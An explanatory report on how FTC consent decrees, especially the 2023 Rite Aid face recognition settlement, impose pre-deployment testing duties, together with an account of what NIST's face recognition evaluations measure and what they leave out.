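# Mandated pre-deployment testing in consent decrees as a model for AI evaluation rules

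## What is a consent decree, and how can it require testing?

A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as its own order, so a company that breaks it can be punished for contempt. Regulators in the United States use consent decrees to end cases without a trial, and a few require a company to test an automated system. The best-known example concerns the drugstore chain Rite Aid's use of face recognition. The government alleged that an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because software had wrongly matched her face to an image in the company's database of suspected wrongdoers. Her mother reported missing work because the girl was so distraught, according to *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, a summary of the allegations by the law firm Manatt.

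In December 2023, Rite Aid settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, and took on a duty to find out how often its software made such mistakes. No federal statute had required it to do so. The settlement barred the company from using face recognition for security for five years. As the FTC explained to other businesses, it also required the company to prove that any similar biometric system was accurate before deploying it.

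### From investigation to settlement

Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The definition does not mention software or error rates. The FTC (2025) describes how it moves from this broad prohibition to a specific order. Staff investigate, usually in private, and can demand documents, testimony and written answers. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they may issue a complaint. The company can fight the charges before an administrative law judge, or it can sign a consent agreement, in which it admits no liability and gives up judicial review. The Commission then invites public comment, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether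 to make the order final. The Commission can also sue in federal court and ask a judge to enter the agreed terms, as it did with Rite Aid.

The terms of a consent decree usually follow the accusations. Law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog reviewed 154 FTC privacy complaints for *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) and found that the agency generally tries to keep an order in proportion to the alleged wrong. A testing duty can arise this way. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested its software before using it, asked its suppliers whether they had tested it, or tracked false matches afterwards. The settlement required the company to do all three.

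Companies settle partly to save money. A first violation of section 5 usually carries no fine, so a company that litigates spends heavily to avoid an order that may cost it little at first. It also faces poor odds in court. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that his staff would not bring a close case. Settling also lets a company go on denying the charges. Rite Aid, for example, said that it disagreed with the allegations but was glad to have an agreement, according to Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023). The agency may accept milder terms than it would seek at trial because settling saves time and avoids the risk of losing.

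The company mostly gives up freedom from supervision. Of the 154 settlement orders that Solove and Hartzog analyzed, 86 had components lasting twenty years, and companies accused of poor data security often accepted an outside assessment every two years. Fighting the FTC does not reliably bring better terms. The hotel group Wyndham fought it over data security, lost in a federal appeals court (*F.T.C. v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp*, Third Circuit, 2015), and settled less than four months later. The law firm Foley Hoag (2015) reported that Wyndham paid nothing and admitted nothing but accepted annual audits, roughly what it could have expected had it settled at the start.

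### Who can enforce a settlement

Lawyers and journalists often call any settlement with a regulator a "consent decree," but the means of enforcement depend on who issued the order.

A consent decree is a court order. If the regulator that brought the case suspects a breach, it returns to the court, and the judge can hold the company in contempt and impose fines or issue further orders.

The FTC can issue a consent order without a judge's approval, but it cannot itself fine a company for violating one. A federal district court sets the penalty in a lawsuit and may add an injunction. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* explains that each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. A company that ignored a single testing duty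 for 100 days would therefore risk about $5.3 million in penalties.

A private settlement is a contract between a company and whoever sued it. Unless a court has made the terms its own order, only the parties can enforce them. They do so by suing for breach, and they usually recover compensation for their loss. A promise to test software does little in such a settlement, because most of the people the software misidentifies are not parties to it. Those people cannot enforce an FTC order either, because section 5 gives consumers no right to sue.

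Rite Aid has agreed to both public kinds. It was already under a 2010 FTC consent order on data security when it agreed to the 2023 settlement, which the FTC filed in court. The agency accused the company of violating the 2010 order.

### Errors and thresholds

A duty to test for accuracy has to specify which kind of error to measure, because a matching system makes two kinds. The false positive rate is the share of cases without a given property that the system wrongly flags. In a shop that checks visitors against a watchlist, this is the share of visitors not on the list who set off an alert. The false negative rate is the share of cases with the property that the system misses. In the shop, these are people on the watchlist who enter without setting off an alert.

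Face recognition software computes a score for how similar two images are and reports a match when the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alerts but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Suppose 10,000 people enter a store in a day and 20 of them are on its watchlist. The rates below are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any system of this kind.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
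|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 30% |
| Innocent visitors flagged (of 9,980) | about 100 | about 10 |
| Listed people flagged (of 20) | 18 | 14 |
| Share of alerts that are wrong | about 85% | about 42% |

At the lower threshold, the false positive rate is only 1%, but most alerts still flag innocent people because innocent visitors outnumber listed ones by about 500 to one. The higher threshold cuts false alerts by 90% but misses four more listed people. Testing can't determine which threshold is right, because that depends on how much harm a wrongful accusation does compared with a missed theft. The store bears all of the loss from a missed theft but little of the harm from a wrongful accusation.

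A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. In the example, a switched-off system would classify 99.8% of visitors correctly, because it would be wrong only about the 20 listed people. The working system at its lower threshold is less accurate, at about 99%.

The British supplier Facewatch advertises its face recognition as 99.98% accurate. *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (Carroll, 2026) reports that Facewatch sent shops more than 50,000 alerts in one month of 2026, and describes customers whom staff had wrongly accused. The accuracy figure means little without knowing what it is a percentage of. If the remaining 0.02% is a share of alerts, about ten of that month's alerts were wrong. If it is a share of innocent faces scanned, the system produces 200 false alerts for every million innocent faces, and the monthly total could be far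 higher.

### Vendors, deployers, testers, assessors and regulators

Several parties are involved when software flags a person, and a testing duty works differently depending on which of them has it.

The vendor that builds a system knows the most about the software but may know very little about how a customer will use it. The deploying company chooses the photographs for the watchlist, often sets the threshold, and tells its staff what to do when an alert arrives. With the work divided this way, neither company may take responsibility for the result. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's first vendor disclaimed in writing any warranty of accuracy, and that Rite Aid used the product without asking whether anyone had tested it. The agency pursued Rite Aid. Michael Atleson, an FTC attorney, said in an interview for Holland & Knight's *The FTC Is Regulating AI* that companies "can't hide behind or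 point fingers at a vendor." He said their best defense was to show that they had chosen the vendor with care and then either monitored the system themselves or obtained reports they could rely on.

In a case from August 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's store in London ordered an innocent customer to leave. The chain apologized but said that its employees had mishandled a valid alert from the Facewatch facial recognition software, which it defended as 99.98% accurate, according to Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026). If that account is right, testing the software alone would not have caught the problem.

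The tester measures performance, and can be the vendor, the deploying company, a hired laboratory or a public body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs comparative trials of face recognition products. An independent assessor checks whether a company is complying with its order. Solove and Hartzog describe a typical FTC assessment, from a 2013 order against the phone maker HTC, in which an outside professional had to list the company's safeguards, explain why they suited its size and activities, and certify that they were effective. An assessor could do much of that work by reading documents and interviewing staff. Under the same model, an assessor could report favorably on a company's face recognition testing program without ever running a photograph through the system.

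The regulator negotiates the order, receives whatever reports it calls for, and decides whether to go to court. It seldom tests anything itself.

### Five questions for any testing duty

A requirement such as "The company shall test its system for accuracy" can be demanding or empty. The answers to five questions show which it is, and the same questions apply to orders, statutes and regulations.

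1. What is measured? A duty to report overall accuracy would let the switched-off system above score 99.8%. A duty to report the false positive rate, store by store and for different groups of customers, would expose the errors that lead to wrongful accusations.
2. What counts as passing? The pass mark may be a number, a comparison with some other system, or a word such as "reasonable". Without one, a company can comply by measuring a bad result and filing it.
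3. Who tests? A vendor wants to sell the product and a deploying company wants to use it. An outsider has less reason to flatter the system but may lack access to the real cameras, watchlist and staff.
4. Who sees the results? They may stay inside the company, go to an assessor or the regulator, or reach the public. Under the privacy orders that Solove and Hartzog studied, companies had to make assessments available to the FTC, which is some way short of publishing them.
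5. What follows from failure? The company may have to switch the system off, repair it, pay a penalty or merely write a plan. The answer also depends on whether anyone with power to act learns of the failure.

The answers affect one another. A strict pass mark achieves little if the company picks the test images, and publishing the results does not help much if the test measures the wrong kind of error.

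### How one company's order guides others

Although a settlement binds only the company that signed it, Solove and Hartzog argue that FTC privacy settlements work like common law, the rules that judges build up through precedent. By 2014 the agency had issued more than 170 privacy complaints, and just one had led to a judicial opinion, so companies looked for the rules in the settlements. The FTC published each complaint with its order and kept new orders similar to old ones. Chris Wolf, a privacy lawyer, told Solove and Hartzog that he read every order immediately and often cited the conduct behind it when advising clients. Toby Levin, a senior FTC attorney until 2005, said the agency meant its orders for "every similarly situated company" and might send warning letters to firms that had not followed them.

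The agency had few other ways to set general standards. Congress had made the procedure for its ordinary consumer protection rules so slow that, by one count in 2010, the agency had not used it to begin a new rule in 32 years. Atleson told Holland & Knight that the FTC was developing its approach to harm from AI products case by case, as it had done with its data security standards. It accordingly ended its commentary on Rite Aid by telling other companies that the case showed the need to test, assess and monitor such systems.

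The objection is that a settlement is a bargain no court has tested. A company may promise more than the law requires because a trial would be expensive or embarrassing. Wolf conceded that companies often settle to avoid publicity when they might have won. Outsiders can send comments to the agency but cannot argue before a judge. *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security* argues that about 50 data security settlements do not amount to common law in the traditional sense, and that contested cases would probably have produced different rules.

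A judge's signature on a consent decree does not fix this. In a 2014 case about the bank Citigroup, another federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, held that a judge should check matters such as whether the terms are lawful, clear and free of collusion, according to JD Supra's summary. The judge may not require proof that the allegations are true. The court wrote that "consent decrees are primarily about pragmatism," as quoted in Goodwin's *Second Circuit Chooses Pragmatism* (2014).

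Solove and Hartzog are persuasive about how lawyers behave, but their critics are more convincing about what a court would enforce. The Third Circuit drew a useful distinction when Wyndham argued that it had no fair warning of what data security the law required. The judges agreed that earlier consent orders were "of little use" as warning, since they admit no liability and focus on a company's future conduct. But the complaints in those earlier cases showed which practices the commissioners considered unlawful, and every allegation in one of them, against CardSystems Solutions, had a close counterpart in the case against Wyndham.

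Other retailers can take the FTC's complaint against Rite Aid as a warning that using face recognition without checking its accuracy may be unfair. The testing routine in the settlement does not bind them, and it is weak evidence of what section 5 requires. The FTC also cannot use the settlement to fine them. When the agency rules that a practice is unfair or deceptive, it can seek civil penalties from other companies that knowingly engage in the practice, but only if the ruling came from a litigated administrative proceeding.

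## What did the Rite Aid order require, and was it ever put to the test?

Rite Aid used face recognition in some of its stores from October 2012 to July 2020. Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from the complaint the FTC (2023) filed with the settlement. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. Rite Aid disputed them. It said the program was a pilot in a limited number of stores and had ended before the FTC began to investigate the technology.

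Rite Aid and the FTC differ less over the size of the program than over what to call it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organizations come to abandon automated systems, puts the number of stores at more than 200. That is roughly a tenth of the 2,284 stores Rite Aid had when it filed for bankruptcy in 2023, according to Fox Business' *Rite Aid closes down all remaining stores after bankruptcy*. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid began with a pilot in a few stores, then expanded the program and ran it for at least seven years, stopping only when it learned that press coverage was imminent. Reuters published an investigation of the program in 2020.

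### What the FTC alleged

The system compared the faces of people entering a store with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people whom Rite Aid suspected of wrongdoing. According to the FTC, many of the watchlist photos were of poor quality. Employees took stills from security cameras, photographed people with their phones, and sometimes photographed a driver's license or the screen of a video monitor. Under Rite Aid's written standards, a face should be evenly lit and squarely aligned, with no glasses, but the company allegedly broke these standards regularly and trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible."

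When a face scored above a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen in consultation with its vendors, the software sent an alert to employees' phones. The alert generally left out the score. For most people on the watchlist, it included an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

Employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020, even though they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. The FTC's better evidence is the time and place of the alerts, which doesn't depend on what employees recorded. In the same months, more than 2,000 alerts came so close in time to alerts for the same person in distant places that one individual could not plausibly have caused them all. A single picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. Another, which employees in the Bronx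 uploaded in May 2020, set off over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Alerts on both coasts within a day are hard to explain except as errors, though distance alone proves little because a shoplifter can travel. Rite Aid could have found these errors by sorting its own alerts by time and place.

These figures can't be used to calculate a false positive rate, because the complaint doesn't say how many people who were not on the watchlist walked past the cameras. The Bronx picture accounted for nearly 5% of all alerts between mid-May and July, which suggests a total of a little over 20,000 for that period. Most of the figures also come from the program's last eight months, when Rite Aid's software let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match." Its original software had no such feature, so there is no comparable record of how that system performed.

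The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not ask its first vendor about accuracy and ran its pilot without working out how often the software was wrong. According to the complaint, Rite Aid again sought no test results when it later switched to a second vendor, although by then it knew or should have known about the false matches. After launch, it neither tested the alerts regularly nor made its vendors do so. An internal presentation that argued for expanding the program listed the reaction of the media and customers as the only risk.

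The FTC also told the press that the software was more likely to produce false positives in stores in communities where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. The evidence in its complaint is less direct. Alerts in those stores were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores than alerts in plurality-White areas, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. Alerts for people on the watchlist with typically feminine names were also more likely to have low scores. It is reasonable to infer that error rates differed too, but a bad photograph can also produce a low score, and photograph quality may have varied between stores. Nobody had measured error rates by group, which was part of the FTC's case.

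The evidence about Latino customers concerns their exposure to the system, not its accuracy. About 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where White people were not the largest group, compared with about 20% of all Rite Aid stores.

### What Rite Aid had to do

The FTC filed the complaint and the proposed settlement together on December 19, 2023. Rite Aid had entered bankruptcy two months earlier, so both the bankruptcy court and the federal district court in Pennsylvania had to approve the deal. Judge Kelley Hodge entered the order on February 26, 2024. In it, Rite Aid agreed to let the Commission reopen its 2010 data security case and modify the old order, which the Commission did on March 5, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) notes that the company did not have to pay a fine.

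The five-year ban on face recognition covered Rite Aid's stores, pharmacies and online shops. Arnold & Porter's *The Crackdown Commences* (2024) notes an exception for certain employment and healthcare uses if the people concerned had expressly consented. All the other terms were to last 20 years. The ban had little effect on the company at first, since it had not used the technology for more than three years.

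Rite Aid also had to delete the photographs and videos from the old program within 45 days, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them, according to *Proposed FTC Order Suggests Blueprint for AI Adoption* (Levi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024). Deleting only the images would have let the company keep any software it had improved with them. Within 60 days, it had to tell every outside party that had received the material to delete it too.

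The testing duty applied to any "automated biometric security or surveillance system," a category broader than face recognition. As Mayer Brown explains, during the ban on face recognition Rite Aid could still introduce other biometric systems, but only if it followed the testing rules. Face recognition would come under the same rules once the ban ended.

Before switching on any such system, Rite Aid had to put a qualified employee in charge and write an assessment of what could go wrong. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the company had to document its accuracy tests in the assessment and consider how the developers had built the algorithms, who lived around the stores where it planned to use them, and whether customers could avoid the system without losing access to services. National Law Review's *FTC Settlement with Rite Aid Mandates AI System Assessment* counts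 about 40 technical requirements for the assessment.

To proceed, Rite Aid needed both the assessment and "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the system's results were likely to be accurate, as Levi and colleagues quote the order. The evidence had to meet standards generally accepted in the relevant scientific fields, and Rite Aid had to weigh it against the whole body of relevant research.

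The law firm Baker Botts reports that once a system was running, Rite Aid had to test it at least once a year "under conditions that materially replicate" those of actual use. That phrase is probably the most valuable in the order, because a vendor could have tested its software on sharp, well-lit portraits and obtained excellent results that had little to do with Rite Aid's blurred stills. The yearly test had to reflect the company's own cameras and pictures. Rite Aid also had to look for statistically significant bias by race, ethnicity, gender, sex, age or disability, separately and in combination. Testing combinations matters because a system can have acceptable error rates for women as a whole and for Black people as a whole while doing much worse for Black women.

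Between tests, the company had to log inaccurate results and remove any person's biometric data that had produced two or more. Under that rule, it would have had to remove the Bronx picture almost at once, because every outcome employees recorded for the picture's alerts was a bad match, even though they recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of them. But the rule relies on somebody recording the errors, and Rite Aid's employees allegedly recorded no outcome for most alerts.

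If the tests went badly, Rite Aid had to shut the system down. FTC staff described this duty in two ways. The FTC's advice to businesses says the company must stop if it has reason to believe that inaccuracies contribute to a risk of harm. The FTC press release is softer, saying Rite Aid must stop if it "cannot control" the risks. Every face recognition system makes some errors, and any false alert in a shop might lead to a wrongful accusation, so hardly any system could stay on under the strict version. The softer version allows time for repairs. It also fits better with another clause, quoted in Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid over Facial Recognition*, that requires the company to "substantially and timely remediate" the risks it identified.

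The order would have given customers information that Rite Aid had previously told its employees to conceal. The company had to post signs about any biometric system and write to each person it added to a watchlist, with limited exceptions, such as for safety. It had to write again if it took action against someone because of an alert. It had seven days to acknowledge a complaint and 30 days to answer it. These notices would also have helped to measure accuracy, because someone who learns that a store has wrongly listed them as a shoplifter has a strong reason to report the mistake, which an employee might not bother to record.

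Finally, the chief executive had to certify to the FTC each year that Rite Aid was complying with the order. Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC'S Rite Aid settlement* adds that the board and senior executives were to receive yearly reports on the monitoring program.

### Strong on method, weak on verification

The order required evidence about accuracy in realistic conditions and for different groups of people, so a single favorable figure would not have been enough.

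The order was much vaguer about what counted as passing. The lawyers' summaries of it list plenty of numbers, including the 30 days for answering a complaint and the two errors that would trigger removal of a person's data, but none reports a maximum error rate or any other numerical pass mark. Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5* (2024) calls the duty "process-based" and traces the design to the FTC's data security orders, which require a company to run a sound program rather than reach a particular score.

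The order's closest thing to a pass mark was the requirement that results be "likely to be accurate," in the words of Levi and colleagues. Rite Aid and the FTC could have disputed whether "results" meant alerts or every decision the software makes about a face. In the invented store with 10,000 visitors a day, if only alerts count, the lower threshold fails because about 85% of its alerts are wrong, while the higher one passes with about 58% right. If every decision counts, both thresholds pass, with 99% or more right.

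There is a reasonable case for not setting a maximum error rate in the order. Rite Aid could not have returned to face recognition until 2029, and a limit that looked strict in 2023 might have been lax by then. A standard tied to accepted science changes as the science does. The order also put the burden of proof on the company. To win the original case at trial, the FTC would have had to prove that Rite Aid's conduct caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. Under the order, it would only have had to show that Rite Aid had switched on a system without sufficient evidence of accuracy. That is easy to show if a company has done no testing, as was alleged of Rite Aid, but harder if it has done mediocre testing, because each side could hire an expert to say what the relevant field accepts.

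Rite Aid itself was responsible for the testing, and no outsider had to check it. The order did require an independent assessor, acceptable to the FTC, to carry out a review every two years. But Arnold & Porter explain that this review covered information security, meaning whether the company protected personal data and where its defenses had gaps. Perkins Coie state that the order appointed no independent assessor for the biometric program. The security review is easy to mistake for a check on the biometric testing. In EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023), a lawyer for the privacy group praised the order's "independent third-party assessments" without mentioning that they did not cover face recognition errors.

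Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who voted for the settlement, seems to have regarded this as a gap. He called the order a "baseline" for an algorithmic fairness program. He warned that companies that broke the law with such systems in future "should be ready to accept the appointment of an independent assessor," according to Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*. Rite Aid got the first, milder version even though it had been accused of breaking an earlier order.

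The test results would have gone to Rite Aid's managers and directors. The company had to keep the materials behind each assessment, and the FTC could monitor compliance, as DLA Piper's *Ensuring ethical AI* (2024) notes. Customers would have learned that they were on the watchlist, but the law firms' summaries mention no duty to publish the accuracy results or routinely send them to the agency.

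The order set a severe penalty for failure, since Rite Aid would have had to turn the system off. But the company itself would have run the test, judged the result and decided whether the shutdown clause applied. Unless a customer complained or an employee reported a problem, the FTC would have learned of a failure only by asking. The yearly certificate gave the chief executive a personal reason to be careful, but it would have depended on what staff reported.

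### The lesson of the 2010 order

Rite Aid was already under an FTC order throughout the years it used face recognition. The order came after television stations and other media reported finding pharmacy labels and job applications in unsecured dumpsters in at least seven cities. In 2010, Rite Aid agreed to protect personal information, choose vendors that could do the same, and document all of this. An independent professional had to assess its data protection program after one year and then every two years, for 20 years.

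The 2010 order, which the FTC attached to its later complaint, counted biometric records as personal information, but it required assessors to look at security. An assessor working under that order would have had no reason to object to a face recognition vendor that protected its pictures perfectly but matched them to the wrong people.

Rite Aid allegedly did badly even on the subject that the assessors did cover. From 2017 onward, it gave personal information to more than 420 outside firms. Many times, it assessed their security by telephone or in meetings and kept no supporting documents, even for vendors it had rated "high risk." Employees had a form with eight standard questions for recording these conversations but often left most of it blank. When the FTC demanded the records in December 2022, there were many vendors that Rite Aid could not show it had taken any steps to check.

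The outside assessors had noticed some of this. PricewaterhouseCoopers warned Rite Aid by January 2020 that it was not consistently reassessing its vendors. Two years later the consulting firm Protiviti repeated the warning and added that risk assessment documents were missing. But only the first assessment under the 2010 order had gone to the FTC automatically. Rite Aid kept the later ones and had to produce them only if the agency asked. The FTC began investigating Rite Aid's compliance in 2020, according to Mayer Brown, but did not sue until almost four years after the first warning.

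If the allegations are right, the assessors did their job, but their warnings changed little because the company could file them away without acting on them. The 2023 settlement addressed this for data security by requiring Rite Aid to give the assessments to the FTC. For biometric testing, it again relied on Rite Aid to keep honest records about itself, which the FTC was accusing it of having failed to do.

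### Nineteen months in force

The order lost its practical effect when Rite Aid's finances collapsed. The chain emerged from its first bankruptcy in September 2024, having closed about 500 stores, and filed for a second in May 2025. By early October 2025 it had closed its last 89 stores (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). Bacon attributes the first bankruptcy largely to competition and to debts increased by opioid litigation, and the FTC case played no visible part in it.

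Rite Aid closed about 19 months after the judge entered the order, with more than three years left on the ban. Some of the order's requirements had come due by then, but the testing clauses had not.

| Duty | When it applied | Did it fall due before the closure? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old images and derived algorithms | Within 45 days | Yes |
| Tell outside recipients to delete them | Within 60 days | Yes |
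| Refrain from face recognition | For five years, until early 2029 | Yes, for about 19 months |
| Chief executive's certificate | Yearly | Yes |
| Assess and test face recognition | Before any use after the ban, then yearly | No |
| Assess and test other biometric systems | Before any use, then yearly | Only if Rite Aid introduced one |
| Notify customers and handle their complaints | When using any biometric system | Only if Rite Aid introduced one |

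Nobody has reported that Rite Aid introduced another kind of biometric system in those months, so the company never had to produce its scientific evidence and the FTC never had to decide whether it was good enough. The order was also not the main reason the stores had no face recognition, because Rite Aid had already given it up in 2020, when the press took an interest.

Even if Rite Aid had stayed in business, the order probably would not have led to a test for years. The company had to test only if it chose to use a biometric system, and the order temporarily banned face recognition, the only such technology it was known to want. If Rite Aid had returned to face recognition as soon as it could, the earliest test would have come in 2029, overseen by an agency that has since changed its policy on bias.

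## What does NIST's testing of face recognition show, and what does it leave out?

The Rite Aid order relied on the company to test its own system and keep the results. NIST, the US government's measurement laboratory, avoids both weaknesses because it sells no face recognition software and publishes the scores from its tests. The tests are meant to help US government and law enforcement agencies decide where and how to use the technology, according to NIST's program overview, *Face Technology Evaluations*. Vendors now advertise their rankings, and Virginia wrote a NIST score into its police law. But NIST tests the software alone, with its own pictures, so a good score is weak evidence of how often a particular shop or police force will accuse the wrong person.

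### How the tests work

To enter the test, a developer sends NIST a compiled software library, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read. NIST tests every library as a black box, through the same programming interface. It feeds in pictures and gets back similarity scores, and it does not report how the software arrived at them. The pictures come from government files such as mugshots, visa applications and border crossings, and NIST does not share them with the developers.

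Each vendor uses its own scale for similarity scores, so a 0.8 from one product can't be compared with a 0.8 from another. NIST therefore finds the threshold at which each algorithm produces a chosen false positive rate, then reports how many genuine matches the algorithm misses at that threshold. In the one-to-one tests, the default rate is one false match per million comparisons. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in March 2026, Iris ID's software missed 1.08% of genuine matches between border photographs at the default rate, ranking 112th among more than 350 algorithms.

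This design makes the results hard to game. Vendors neither choose nor have access to NIST's test pictures, so they can't pick ones their software handles well or train it on them. Fixing the false positive rate also stops a vendor from lowering the match threshold until its software misses almost nobody and then advertising the low miss rate.

The tests also run continually, so buyers can compare this year's software with last year's. NIST reported in 2018 that at least 28 developers had algorithms that outperformed the best one from late 2013. But a developer that could enter every week might tune its software to the hidden pictures by trial and error. In NIST's *IREX 10*, a similar program for iris recognition, developers may submit software at any time.

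### Checking one face or searching millions

NIST runs separate tests for two tasks. In one-to-one verification, the software compares two pictures and decides whether they show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. In one-to-many search, it compares one picture with a gallery of them. Rite Aid's system did this with the face of everyone who came in, and police do it when they search mugshots for a suspect.

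An excellent error rate in the first task can be a terrible one in the second, because every picture in the gallery is another chance of a false match. Suppose the software has a probability *f* of wrongly matching any two strangers, and a search consists of *N* independent comparisons. The chance that a search for someone who isn't in the gallery produces at least one false match is then 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With *f* at one in a million, NIST's default for one-to-one tests, the formula gives these results:

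| Pictures in the gallery | Searches that produce a false match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | about 1% |
| 1,000,000 | about 63% |
| 12,000,000 | nearly all |

Real products can do much better than this. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page on how error rates vary between groups, some search software does not work as a series of separate comparisons, so the formula does not apply to it and only a search test can measure its error rate. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, one of the competing vendors, reports that the best algorithm in a search of 12 million mugshots missed 0.12% of the people it should have found, with a false positive rate of 0.3%.

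Comparing search results requires both the miss rate and the false positive rate. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported a miss rate of 0.15% for software from the Japanese company NEC. That is slightly worse than the other system's 0.12%, but NEC's false positive rate was 0.1%, a third of the other system's. News reports often give only one of the two rates. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* (February 2023) led with a 99.88% success rate for the company Idemia in the 12-million-mugshot test.

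Searches also differ in how their results are used. Some systems act automatically on any score above a threshold (NIST's example is boarding an aircraft). Detectives usually use software that returns a list of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance, for a person to review. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, point out that the false positive rate of such a search is 100% by design, because the software will return, say, 50 candidates even if the suspect is not in the gallery. Who falls under suspicion then depends on the reviewer's skill, which NIST's software tests do not measure.

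### Error rates for different groups

Much of the earlier debate about bias in face recognition relied on two studies that found that software for guessing a person's gender performed poorly on Black women. Grother and colleagues objected that guessing gender is a different technology from face recognition. Their own study, which NIST published in December 2019, tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people.

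The photographs came from US mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshot collection included a record of race. For the other collections, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and limited the analysis to 24 countries that had seen little long-distance immigration.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration photographs, which were of good quality, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces instead. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women had more false positives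 than men, and children and the elderly had more than the middle-aged.

Most academic studies had compared groups after adjusting the threshold to give each group the same false positive rate. That adjustment hides differences in false positives, which matter to a customer who is wrongly accused. Grother and colleagues instead applied one threshold to everyone, as nearly all working systems do.

The ratios need careful reading because one group's false positive rate can be 100 times another's and still be tiny. Such a difference may not matter much for unlocking a phone, but it can matter a great deal in a large search, where small chances of error add up. A few developers supplied highly accurate search algorithms whose false positives did not differ detectably between groups, so a buyer who compared products could have avoided much of the bias.

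The 2019 figures describe software that is now seven years old. NIST has since replaced them with tables for one-to-one algorithms, last updated in March 2025. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then calculates the false match rate for each of 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. The comparisons pair people of the same sex, age band and region, who are harder to tell apart than two people chosen at random.

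NIST also explains why misses and false positives call for different remedies. Misses depend heavily on how the photo is taken. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. False positives differ between groups even when the photos are pristine, and one possible cause is training the software on too few faces from a group. Replacing blurred stills like Rite Aid's would therefore reduce errors but might not make error rates equal across groups.

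### From a ranking to a shop door

Entering the tests is voluntary, so a vendor with poor results can leave and keep selling. NIST said that participants made up a substantial majority of the industry, but seven developers dropped out and nine joined between two rounds in 2018.

NIST also sets no pass mark. It publishes error rates and rankings, and its reports carry a notice that naming a product does not amount to recommending it. One vendor, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced in August that it had come first in most scenarios in the latest search tests, including the largest, which had a gallery of 12 million. Rankings help a buyer choose between products, but they don't establish that any of them is good enough for the buyer's purpose. Vendors can also exaggerate, as the FTC accused IntelliVision of doing.

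The product on sale may not be the one NIST tested, because the algorithms in the 2019 study were prototypes that developers did not necessarily offer to customers. Even identical software may perform differently with a customer's own cameras, watchlist, threshold and staff. Grother and colleagues told system owners to "know their algorithm" and said it would usually help to measure its accuracy on their own images. The Rite Aid order would have required the company to follow that advice.

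Much depends on the customer's circumstances. In an invented example, a chain of shops scans 400,000 visitors a day, and 1 in 10,000 of them is on its watchlist. Its system has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 10%.

| | Visitors per day |
|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 40 |
| On the watchlist and flagged | 36 |
| Not on the watchlist | 399,960 |
| Not on the watchlist but flagged | about 400 |
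| Share of alerts that are right | 36 of about 436, or 8% |

Even with a false positive rate of only 0.1%, about 11 of every 12 alerts point at someone who isn't on the watchlist. For half the alerts to be right, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. If 1 visitor in 100 were on the watchlist, about 90% of the same software's alerts would be right. NIST can't supply the share of alerts that are right, because it depends on how many of the shop's visitors are on the watchlist.

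Because false positive rates differ between groups, the false alerts are not spread evenly. Suppose 10% of the visitors belong to a group with ten times the false positive rate of everyone else, while the overall rate stays at 0.1%. That group would receive about 210 of the 400 false alerts.

### Testing the software that police actually use

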